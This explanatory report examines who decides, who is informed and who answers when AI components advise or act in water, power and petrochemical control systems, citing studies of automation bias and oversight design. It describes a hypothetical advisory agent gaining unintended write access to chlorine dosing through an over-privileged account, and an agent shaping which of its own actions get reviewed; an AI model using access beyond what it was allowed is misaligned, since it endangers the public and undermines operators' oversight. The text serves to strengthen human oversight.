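# Accountability for automated decisions in AI-supported control systems: who decides, who is told, and who responds when the system fails

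## What is an AI-supported control system, and what does accountability for one mean?

An AI-supported control system is a control system with at least one AI component. Control systems run physical processes, such as balancing a power grid, keeping up the pressure in water mains, or moving parts along a factory line. The AI component is a learned model or an AI agent (software that uses such models to act on its own), and its output goes either to the controls or to the people who operate them. Automated decisions in these systems have physical effects, such as opening a valve or slowing a pump, and a bad decision can hurt people who never knew there was one to make.

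Accountability for these decisions is the duty to explain them to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Asset owners, the organisations that own or run the plant, had that duty long before machine learning. A learned model increases the number of companies involved in a decision and can make it harder for all of them to explain why it was made.

### The control loop, and a water works

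Engineers describe automatic control as a loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out its parts in a 2023 guide to securing industrial equipment. A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller uses the measurement and a target, called the set point, to calculate a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the correction, and the sensor measures again. This is a closed loop, because the output affects the next input. In an open loop, the equipment follows established settings whatever the result, and in manual mode, people control the process entirely.

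Chlorine dosing at a water works is one example of a control system. An analyser measures the chlorine still present in the treated water (the residual), a controller compares the reading with the set point, and a dosing pump speeds up or slows down. This process is routine, but choosing the dose to aim for is harder. Too little chlorine leaves a risk of infection, while too much breaks legal limits, and chlorine also reacts with organic matter to form by-products that researchers have linked to several cancers. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* that demand and organic matter change with the hour and the season, and the chlorine decays on its way through the pipes. They tested their AI dosing controllers only in simulation, since nobody can experiment on a network that people are drinking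 from.

At a water treatment plant, the operator at the console usually sets the chemical dose and, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), often has to estimate what the water needs. K-water, South Korea's public water company, has gone further than most in handing this job to software. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes the old routine: the operator checks a laboratory test and a reference table of past results, sets the dose by hand, and takes more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. Now, models trained on one to three years of plant data recalculate the dose every one to five minutes. For chlorine, they use residual readings, the current injection rate and the temperature to predict how long the water will stay in the settling basin and how much chlorine will evaporate, then calculate a new injection rate. According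 to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the company finished its pilot at the Hwaseong works in April 2022, and Shin reports that 43 plants now use the system.

If a model sets a wrong dose, the error may lie with people outside the control room who chose its data, built it or approved it. Shin's promise of "zero human error" in the slides is more a slogan than a finding.

The chlorine example has two nested loops. The inner loop holds the dose at a set point, and the outer loop determines that set point. NIST describes nested loops like these, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. An AI component that sets the dose belongs to the outer loop, while an ordinary controller still drives the pump.

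### Operational technology and its levels

The general name for such equipment is operational technology (OT), which means hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. OT increasingly uses the same networks and operating systems as office computing, but its priorities are different. The main concern in an office system is the data, while NIST puts human safety first in OT and protection of the process second. Timing also matters, because a late control signal can be as bad as a wrong one. An office worker can restart a computer that misbehaves, but many industrial processes run continuously and cannot tolerate even a short interruption, so owners plan outages days or weeks ahead.

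NIST gives office components a life of three to five years and operational technology (OT) components 10 to 15, sometimes longer. A dosing controller may therefore stay in use through several generations of the models that supply its inputs. Some OT components run on operating systems that no supplier supports any more. Both the supplier and the user have to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, so the software industry's habit of correcting faults with quick updates suits these systems poorly.

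Engineers commonly sort operational technology (OT) and the networks around it into the levels of the Purdue model, which runs from the devices that touch the process (level 0) up to the company's business systems (level 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) matches AI uses to these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

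| Purdue level | What sits there | An AI use in the joint guidance | At a water works (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or line | Light, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help to keep a known safe state | The controller that drives the pump |
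| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control software and the operator's screens | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting the operator | The display of dose and residual |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Plant-wide management systems and archives of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommending actions to operators | A model that recommends a dose |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | The company's ordinary IT | Improving workflows, including with language models and agents | Chemical purchasing, cost reports |

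The agencies write that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the owner has exported from the plant. Their examples for levels 2 and 3 include only alerts, predictions and recommendations. K-water's models go beyond these examples because they set the dose for a whole works.

### Informing, recommending, acting

The level tells an engineer where an AI component sits. For accountability it matters more what happens to the output.

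A component can inform the operator without making the decision. NSF reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and other institutions trained a model to predict the chlorine residual, using records from a treatment plant in the US state of Georgia. Such a forecast does not change who chooses the dose. American plants mostly seem to want this kind of help. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* (2026) describes utilities that use machine learning to improve operators' awareness, not to automate the work.

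The model can also recommend a figure on the screen, which the operator accepts, changes or ignores. The difference between informing and recommending can be small, since a forecast that the residual will fall below the limit by noon already strongly suggests what to do.

An acting component sends its figure straight to the controller as the new set point, though the model and the figure can be the same as in a component that only advises. The South Korean company SK Ecoplant moved from advising to acting in August 2024. Its earlier AI suggested operating methods to staff at its water treatment plants, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*, and the new version was to choose a method and carry it out without them. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater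 Disinfection* (August 2026) announces a full-scale American trial of machine-learning control of disinfectant dosing at a water reclamation plant, with the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts among the investigators. The plant treats wastewater, so a wrong dose would not go directly into drinking water.

At the Hwaseong works, AI calculates the injection rates for dosing, and the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's notes on the site describe human involvement as minimal, though it still has 25 employees. Monsia and colleagues call human control "practically infeasible". That is plausible for the system they consider, a whole pipe network with five injection points and a new decision every five minutes, but it does not apply to a single dose at a single works, which operators have long set themselves. NIST accepts that people may be too slow or too inconsistent for some control tasks, but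 holds that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical ones. CISA and its partners are more cautious about components that act than about those that advise, because a problem can escalate before the operator is aware of it.

### How a learned model differs from fixed control logic

Older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote down, such as raising the pump speed by a set amount when the residual falls below a set value. Anyone with the training can read such a rule before it goes into service and find it again after an accident. A machine-learning model has no such rules and relies instead on statistical relationships learned from past data. Operators use these models because they can handle combinations of conditions that no engineer would have thought to list.

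One drawback is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because it receives data unlike its training data or because someone alters the process. The Georgia model was trained on one year of records, which included only one summer. A new upstream farm, a wetter autumn or a replacement analyser could each make conditions at the works differ from those in the training data, even if no equipment fails. Fixed rules also go out of date, but an engineer can read an outdated rule and see that it assumes the old analyser.

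The second difference is opacity, which bears most directly on accountability. CISA and its partners warn that when a model's reasoning is difficult to follow, errors are harder to diagnose and systems are harder to audit. Tools for explaining models exist, but the agencies call it an open question whether they are adequate for OT. An operator who followed a recommendation may be able to prove that the screen showed 1.8 milligrams per litre without knowing why the model produced that figure.

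Retraining can also change how a model responds to identical readings from one week to the next. Updating fixed logic changes behaviour too, but an engineer can compare the old and new versions and see which line is different. Some products now learn while in service. The supplier RLCore, for example, offers water plants a "continual learning intelligence layer" that works alongside their existing controls (*RLCore Unveils RLTune*, Water Online, June 2026). An investigator would then need to know the model's state at the minute of the bad dose, and that state may be lost unless somebody kept a copy.

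Language models can give different answers to the same question, because their developers usually build in some randomness, and an answer can be plausible but false. In December 2025 the agencies advised that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

### The parties

At the water works, the operator watches the chlorine residual and accepts or changes the dose. The asset owner is the water company. (In official texts, "owners" and "operators" often both mean companies.) An equipment supplier sold the company its pumps, analysers and controllers. A model developer trained the dose model, and an integrator connected it to the equipment, which includes deciding what the pump does when the model sends no value. The regulator enforces the limits on chlorine. The people who drink the water have no contract with the developer and have probably never heard of it.

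The US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 framework for AI in critical infrastructure also gives duties to cloud and computing providers. WaterISAC, a security information service for the water sector, summarises the framework for its members.

One company may hold several of these roles. At Hwaseong, K-water is the asset owner. According to *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, BizData led a consortium of 16 smaller companies to build the system, and two companies handled the part that classifies the incoming water and automates chemical dosing. Yet K-water also describes the technology as its own, and Shin reports that it has transferred 25 patents to seven private companies. If one of those companies sells a dosing model to a works abroad, part of that model's history lies with K-water, which has no role at that site.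 Such a chain shows why CISA and its partners want owners to agree duties explicitly with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, people use "accountability", "responsibility" and "liability" interchangeably. Responsibility for a task means having to do it. For example, the operator on the night shift has to check the residual even if no one ever asks about it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty.

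*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists that a sanction must be possible, even if none follows, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also fits a water company and its regulator.

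It also excludes some things that people often offer as accountability. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. By the same reasoning, a complete log of what the dose model did is evidence for a forum, but it cannot replace an actor who has to justify having used the model.

Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability". English texts also blur the distinction between accountability and responsibility. NIST has senior executives accept "complete responsibility and accountability" for safety incidents that result from cyber incidents. CISA and its partners write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", but they don't specify which humans.

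Suppose a week of storms washes far more organic matter into the river than the dose model's training data covered. The model recommends a dose that would suit an ordinary week. The operator accepts it, the residual at the far end of the network drops below the legal minimum, and people fall ill. The operator was responsible for setting the dose. The water company is accountable, which means the regulator can summon its managers, ask why they relied on a model with no storms in its training data, and order them to switch it off. If a court finds that the supplier sold the model as fit for storm conditions when it was not, the supplier may be liable.

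Small changes to the example would shift who is responsible for what. If the company had trained the model itself, there would be no outside supplier of the model to sue, and accountability and liability might both rest with the company. If the model had acted directly instead of making recommendations, the operator would have had nothing to accept, and their task would have been to watch the system and notice problems in time.

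## Who decides when an AI component recommends or acts?

A decision consists of several jobs, which people and software can share in many ways. In the storm example, the operator made the final choice by accepting the model's dose. But the model had already weighed the readings, forecast the residual and discarded every other dose, and the operator saw none of those steps.

### Stages and levels of automation

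*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, its standard way of dividing a decision into stages. A person or a machine must gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. Designers can automate each of these four stages to a different degree, so it makes little sense to ask only whether a plant is automated.

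At the water works, the analyser automates data collection and the controller automates the action. A forecasting model automates the analysis as well. Sending the model's output straight to the controller also automates the choice of what to do, which was the operator's main decision.

For choosing and acting, the paper uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for undersea robots. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and must inform the person afterwards. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if its own program calls for it, and at level 10 not at all.

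The scale measures formal authority. An operator who checks every suggested dose against a laboratory test and one who clicks "accept" all night both work at level 4, although the second decides very little. The level also doesn't identify who decided which options the computer could offer.

Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that designers choose a level of automation by first considering how it would affect the people involved, including their workload, awareness of the process and skills. Designers should then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. On this basis, a plant can reasonably use a high level of automation for analysis and a much lower one for choosing an action.

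### What the operator's silence means

Asset owners mostly argue about levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5 the system needs the operator's approval before it acts, at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action, and at level 7 it acts and tells the operator afterward. The same AI component can propose the same action at all three levels. In practice, the difference is that if the operator does nothing, the system doesn't act at level 5 but does at levels 6 and 7.

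When an action needs a person's approval (a human in the loop), the system does not act if nobody responds. Developers of AI agents often build them this way. The software company Temporal publishes an example in which an agent proposes an action, pauses if the action counts as risky, and cancels it if a person refuses or the time limit runs out. The agent can wait for hours or days, which does no harm to a purchase order. But a water main that is losing pressure needs a faster response, and the cancelled action may have been the right one.

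A component that acts unless someone vetoes it announces the action, runs a countdown, and then proceeds if there is no response. The operator may have read the message and agreed with it, or may have been on the telephone about another alarm, or the screen may have frozen. The log looks the same in every case. An asset owner that tells a regulator its operator "had the opportunity to intervene" has therefore not shown that the operator saw the message or agreed with the action.

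When the operator learns of an action only after the component has taken it, silence has no effect. The operator can try to reverse the action, which is easy enough for a pump speed but impossible for a dose that people have already drunk.

Requiring approval protects against wrong actions but not against missed ones. Suppose the model recommends more chlorine as the storm arrives, while the operator is busy with a failed pump. If the change needs approval, the old dose continues and the residual falls. If the change goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, the new dose is applied. The approval rule would protect the public if the model were wrong about the storm. Whoever chooses the default therefore has to weigh the harm of an unwanted action against the harm of a missing one, which is a public health judgement even if it appears in the software as a timeout setting.

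### A fault that leaves 60 seconds

Sometimes there is too little time for any of this to matter. Process safety time is the time between a fault and a dangerous event if nobody and nothing intervenes. Imagine a chemical reactor that loses its cooling and has a process safety time of 60 seconds. The operator needs 10 seconds to detect the fault, 45 to diagnose it and 20 to carry out the response:

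10 + 45 + 20 = 75 seconds

The operator is 15 seconds too late. A better alarm would not help enough, because even with instant detection the remaining steps take 45 + 20 = 65 seconds.

With an AI component added, the system detects the fault after 10 seconds, diagnoses it at once and asks the operator to approve a response. The response takes 20 seconds, so it has to begin by second 40 to finish by second 60. That gives the operator 30 seconds, which is enough time to approve the response but not to check it first, because their own diagnosis would take 45 seconds.

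A veto has the same timing problem. An operator who starts diagnosing the fault at second 10 understands it at second 55, 15 seconds after the last moment at which the response could have begun. If the operator were notified later instead, the component could act at second 10 and finish at second 30, and the operator would work out what had happened 25 seconds later.

Even if the asset owner wrote "human in the loop" into its procedures for this fault and the operator approved every time, no person would be making an informed decision during that minute. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted highly automating the choice in cases like this, where a person cannot reliably respond in time. They gave the example of a nuclear plant that drops its control rods without waiting for an operator.

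### The people who decided earlier

Several people decided what would happen to the reactor, perhaps two years before the cooling failed. A process engineer chose the pressure at which the system intervenes. A developer at the supplier chose the confidence level the model must reach before it acts, and an integrator chose what the system does when two sensors give conflicting readings. A manager signed the document that put these settings into service. Another manager gave one operator three units to watch, which is partly why a diagnosis takes 45 seconds.

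These people may not know that they made the decision. The engineer who sets the trip point of a conventional emergency shutdown usually does, because the job is to specify what happens when nobody has time to think. An AI component's limits can be set less deliberately. The supplier ships a default range that its developers intend as a placeholder, the integrator keeps it on the assumption that the supplier had a reason for it, and the manager approves the project without ever seeing it. Each of them could honestly say that they thought someone else had decided.

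For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed a consultant who works on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies. Engineers had extended one vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. During a trial in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not autonomy itself. The engineers had given the vehicle new authority, though they may well have thought of it as adding a feature. Skipping the tests would have been the same lapse with ordinary navigation software.

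An asset owner should be able to name the person who chose each limit on an AI component and show that this person knew whether an operator would have time to step in. If it can't, the limit is an accident of how the system was configured, and the operator on shift is likely to get the blame for it.

### Power, aviation and petrochemicals

In the power industry, it is unusually clear which humans decide. In North America, the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time must hold a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. These operators can order a power station to change its output, or cut power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

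AI is used in these control rooms mainly to advise operators. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, for more than 27 million customers. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators recommendations so they can decide faster. The two tools it lists as already in use are less directly involved in control. One forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, and the other flags unusual prices in the electricity market. The paper describes language models as supportive tools that need expert oversight.

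This is not a settled principle. In the same review, ERCOT hopes that AI-driven automation will reduce manual errors and improve real-time control. A certified operator also has firmer authority over the choice than over the analysis behind it. An operator authorized to black out a suburb to protect the grid still relies on a forecast of how much power that suburb will use at six o'clock.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), grades AI systems on four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person, who may be making a decision. At level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight. At level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

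EASA's guidance on Level 3 is the newest. In June 2026, the agency opened a consultation on a draft covering operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The binding rules are still being developed. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and a second proposal is intended to connect them to existing aviation rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes a scheme that classifies AI systems by their level of authority and, as an additional criterion, their effect on safety.

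EASA also has a test for the software tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification. Under this test, the reactor operator's approval would not count as verification, because the operator has no time to check the diagnosis. EASA similarly warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advises authorities to ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The level number does not specify who is responsible, so the applicant has to state it.

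In a 2025 trial with the automation supplier Honeywell, the plastics producer Borouge gave AI direct control at its petrochemical plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) announces that the proof of concept succeeded. Russ Ford of Honeywell writes in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026) that an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight, and that it did so in closed loop, so nobody had to pass its corrections on to the equipment. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward “autonomous control rooms” with Borouge Pilot* (2026) describes the resulting product, Experion Cognition, as making decisions as well as monitoring the plant.

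The trial took place in live production. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports that the agent could raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These figures are the company's projections from a pilot, and they don't show how the agent would handle a rare fault that didn't occur during the pilot.

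According to Ford's title, "operators" will decide how much authority industrial AI gets. In places, Ford clearly uses the word for the person at the console, who needs to understand what the system is responsible for. Elsewhere it seems to mean the company, since a console operator does not decide whether a plant adopts closed-loop AI. This ambiguity is common in the industry, and it could lead readers to think that console operators had agreed to a system when the company's board made the decision to buy it.

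### What practitioners expect, and a proposal for assigning authority

The underwater vehicle example comes from 18 interviews with senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Bosch and colleagues chose people from varied industries, including telecommunications, defence, cars, banking and energy, and asked mainly about generative AI in software engineering. Few of the interviewees run physical plants, so the study is better evidence of how experienced engineers think about authority than of what happens in control rooms.

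Nearly all of them treated human approval as the current default, and many expected to move towards supervision. The underwater-vehicle consultant supported keeping a human in the loop in the energy industry and wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. A bank required human approval for all its AI systems as company policy. A software architect working on driver assistance was much more pessimistic about the evidence for any such release, saying that the tools and methods for a proper safety case did not yet exist.

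Authority also varied within single organisations. One company let agents analyse and modernise old software autonomously but kept high-stakes decisions about its architecture for people. Bosch and colleagues conclude that an organisation should match the authority it gives AI to its testing, technical barriers, records and staff skills, rather than treat more autonomy as better. Giving AI more authority than these can support creates danger, while giving it less creates needless friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for testing, which is fair given the small sample, but the underwater vehicle fits it well.

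*Resilience Meets Autonomy*, by Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) of the Arctic University of Norway, addresses more directly how to allocate decisions. It matches four modes of oversight to kinds of work in critical infrastructure.

| Mode | The person's part | Where the proposal would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds; stopping a cascade of electrical failures |
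| Human on the loop | Watches, and can override or take control | Steady operation; predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, where errors could do major harm |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for calling in people | Crises and disaster recovery |

They expect that a system may switch modes or run several at once, depending on the risk, the time available and the operator's mental load. They also draw on international standards work to argue that high autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

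This proposal is conceptual and untested in any trial, and its criteria can conflict. Grave consequences call for approval, but a short response time rules it out, and the 60-second reactor has both. Sharma and Pursiainen would seemingly give priority to response time, because they allow full automation where people are physically too slow, provided the design itself assures safety. For a fault like the reactor's, safety then depends almost entirely on meeting that condition.

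For robots that inspect pipes and dams in water systems, they want human approval wherever an intervention affects safety or continuity of service. This rule would be hard to apply to chlorine dosing, which also affects safety. K-water's models produce a new dose every one to five minutes, so an operator who had to approve each one would face between 288 and 1,440 approvals a day for one chemical and, once tired, would soon approve them without reading.

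A more workable arrangement is for a named person to approve a range of doses in advance. The model can adjust the dose within that range, but going outside it requires fresh approval. This applies the human-in-command mode to routine operation. Sharma and Pursiainen assign that mode mainly to crises, yet the fully automated systems they describe also run within safety constraints that a person has to define in advance. Human in command therefore looks more like the basis of the other three modes than a separate fourth option.

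### Who grants an AI agent its permissions?

The limits on a dosing model are mostly numerical. An AI agent can use many tools, so its limits are mostly permissions, meaning the accounts and credentials that let it read data, alter files or send commands. Ford wants plants to have explicit rules about what AI may recommend, what it may execute, and when people or existing automation take precedence. Such rules constrain an agent only if its permissions match them.

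What company policy allows an agent to do can easily differ from what its account lets it do. For example, the water works might install an agent to predict pump failures, under a policy that allows it only to advise. The agent needs vibration readings, and to save a week of paperwork, the system administrator connects it through an existing engineering account that can already read them. The same account can write to the dosing controller, so the agent can now set the chlorine dose, although nobody at the company decided to allow this.

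Guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and four other agencies lists excessive privileges among the main risks of AI agents in critical infrastructure. An attacker who takes over an agent gains access to everything the agent can access. The agencies also warn that agents' opacity makes accountability hard to trace. They recommend introducing agents in small steps, with explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight. At the water works, explicit accountability would mean that the manager responsible for the chlorine dose must approve any account that can change it. The administrator should not be able to grant that power as a side effect of fixing a connection.

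Someone also has to set the rules for approval. In Temporal's example, only risky actions go to a person, and the agent carries out the others automatically, so whoever defines "risky" decides which actions a person sees. If the developer leaves that judgement to the model, the agent helps decide which of its own actions are reviewed.

A telecommunications architect in the interview study said that separate AI systems should generate a program and the guardrails meant to restrain it, just as programmers should not be the only testers of their own code. Asset owners could apply the same separation to people, so that the team that wants an agent to succeed does not set its permissions.

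### How much authority should the machine have?

The equipment must respond to the 60-second fault automatically, because waiting for a person would take too long. Many other decisions leave time for a person but might still go better without one. K-water's old manual routine was slow to catch sudden changes in the water, and fatigue does not affect a model during a night shift. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for limits on autonomy but admit that stress and overload damage human judgement in a crisis, which weakens the case for leaving crisis decisions to people. Several of the practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed also found that AI output was growing faster than anyone's capacity to review it.

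Ford expects that AI may soon be able to take on more responsibility than organisations are willing to give it. The claim is hard to dismiss because an agent already corrects faults in a working petrochemical plant, though one would expect this view from a Honeywell author, since the company sells such systems.

Better AI can also give decisions back to people. Ford reports that another Honeywell product, at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, predicted potential alarm incidents up to 10 minutes ahead. Ten minutes is eight times the 75 seconds that the reactor's operator needed, and would give the operator time to diagnose the fault, consult an engineer and choose a response. But 10 minutes is the maximum, and no plant can rely on a warning that sometimes arrives only 30 seconds ahead. An asset owner with a good predictive model can still choose whether to let the machine correct the problem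 early or use the extra time to let a person decide.

Some decisions seem worth keeping for people even if a model would make them quickly and well. When a grid runs short of power, someone has to choose which districts lose supply. A model can calculate the smallest cut that keeps the grid stable, but it cannot settle how much a hospital's supply should count against a factory's. The people who lose power are entitled to put that question to someone accountable for the choice. For similar reasons, Sharma and Pursiainen reserve strategic trade-offs in a crisis for people, and they add that conditions are least likely to resemble a model's training data during a crisis.

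Operators who hand over all routine decisions may also be poorly prepared for the exceptional ones that the rules reserve for them. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on AI in network operation partly out of concern that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven results affect the grid.

Decisions reserved for humans do not always stay that way. A defence practitioner told Bosch and colleagues that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, and that this law held back autonomy more than any technical limit did. The practitioner expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

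In industry the pressure is likely to be commercial and much less visible. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* lists wider responsibilities for each operator among the product's eventual benefits. An operator with more equipment to watch will probably need longer to understand a fault in any part of it. A veto that gave the operator a real choice when the plant bought the system could then become a formality, even if no one changed the settings.

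## How reliably do human supervisors catch an AI component's errors?

An approval step or a veto protects people only if the operator notices when the AI component is wrong. Researchers were testing how well people catch machine errors long before machine learning was used in control rooms. Participants in their studies have missed from about a fifth to four fifths of these errors, depending on the task and on who was monitoring.

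### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervising automation is harder than it looks. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge was writing about conventional control computers in process plants and aircraft, but most of her argument is about the operator, so it also applies to AI components.

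Taking over is difficult because skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent two years watching a model set the chlorine dose may now be an inexperienced one. Operators will also have to take over in bad conditions, probably during something like the storm, when the job requires more skill than usual.

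When the alarm sounds, an operator who has only been watching the plant also has to work out what it has been doing. Bainbridge writes that when people controlled plants by hand, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

According to experiments, even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A common remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

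Paying more attention would not solve the whole problem. The owner installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, but then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge thought such checking was impossible. The operator can judge only whether a result looks acceptable. At the water works, the operator would catch a dose of 18 milligrams per litre but miss one of 1.8 on a day when the river water required 2.4.

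Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A learned model often doesn't, because it still produces a figure when given readings unlike anything in its training data, and that figure appears in the usual place on the screen.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes experiments that measured part of what Bainbridge predicted. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid, ordinary software rather than AI, that announced events and gave instructions.

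Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Skitka counted an omission error when a student missed an event because the aid did not announce it, and a commission error when a student followed an instruction from the aid that the gauges or map contradicted. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output or silence over other evidence.

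On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did not think the machine infallible. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so they underrated it and followed it anyway. (Those who expected more failures did make fewer of these errors.)

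Even so, the aided students did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. But the aid also introduced a kind of error that unaided people hardly ever make. An asset owner that looks only at average performance will miss it.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task closer to running a plant than a joystick task is. They simulated a space capsule's life-support system, which regulates oxygen, pressure and temperature automatically until something breaks. Their 56 engineering students had to find the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute that the repair took. Some students worked without an aid. The others had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, one that also listed the actions to take, or one that did everything once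 the student approved.

Students with an aid performed better and reported less workload. But those with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control, and students showed automation bias with every aid. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with a similar task, in which 21% of participants in one study and 75% in another accepted a wrong diagnosis. Those who accepted it had generally not checked the readings that would have exposed the error. Participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip this check.

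The 2012 results suggest that some people see the contradicting reading and discount it, while others open the right display without taking in what it shows. This complicates accountability, because a log can record that the operator opened the trend display at 02:14 without showing whether they noticed anything.

One older experiment goes against the pattern. Participants whose aid acted unless somebody vetoed it cross-checked its diagnoses more, and coped better after it failed, than participants whose aid only advised. This would favour the veto design, but Manzey and colleagues warn that the two groups worked under different time pressure and that practice affected the results.

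### Control rooms

The study closest to a full control-room experiment used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups. The first group worked with unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI tool that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to fix it.

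In the two simpler faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with only on-screen procedures. In the hardest fault, a reactor at risk of overheating during a flood of alarms, the AI made almost no difference, even though an owner would most want its help there.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first and that many preferred the written procedures. Some tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The experiment shows how easily people pass over good advice, but it doesn't supply a catch rate for bad advice because it measured only how well participants dealt with plant faults.

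There is even less evidence from power grids. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to measure grid operators' use of an AI recommender with heart monitors, trust questionnaires and penalty scores for unnecessary switching, but it reports on only one pilot participant. GridOptions, a recommender already in service, offers operators a choice of plans for relieving overloaded lines up to a day ahead, and they keep full control over what happens. But *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls the use of AI decision support in these control rooms "still in its infancy". How often their operators would catch a bad plan seems to be unknown.

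### What medicine adds

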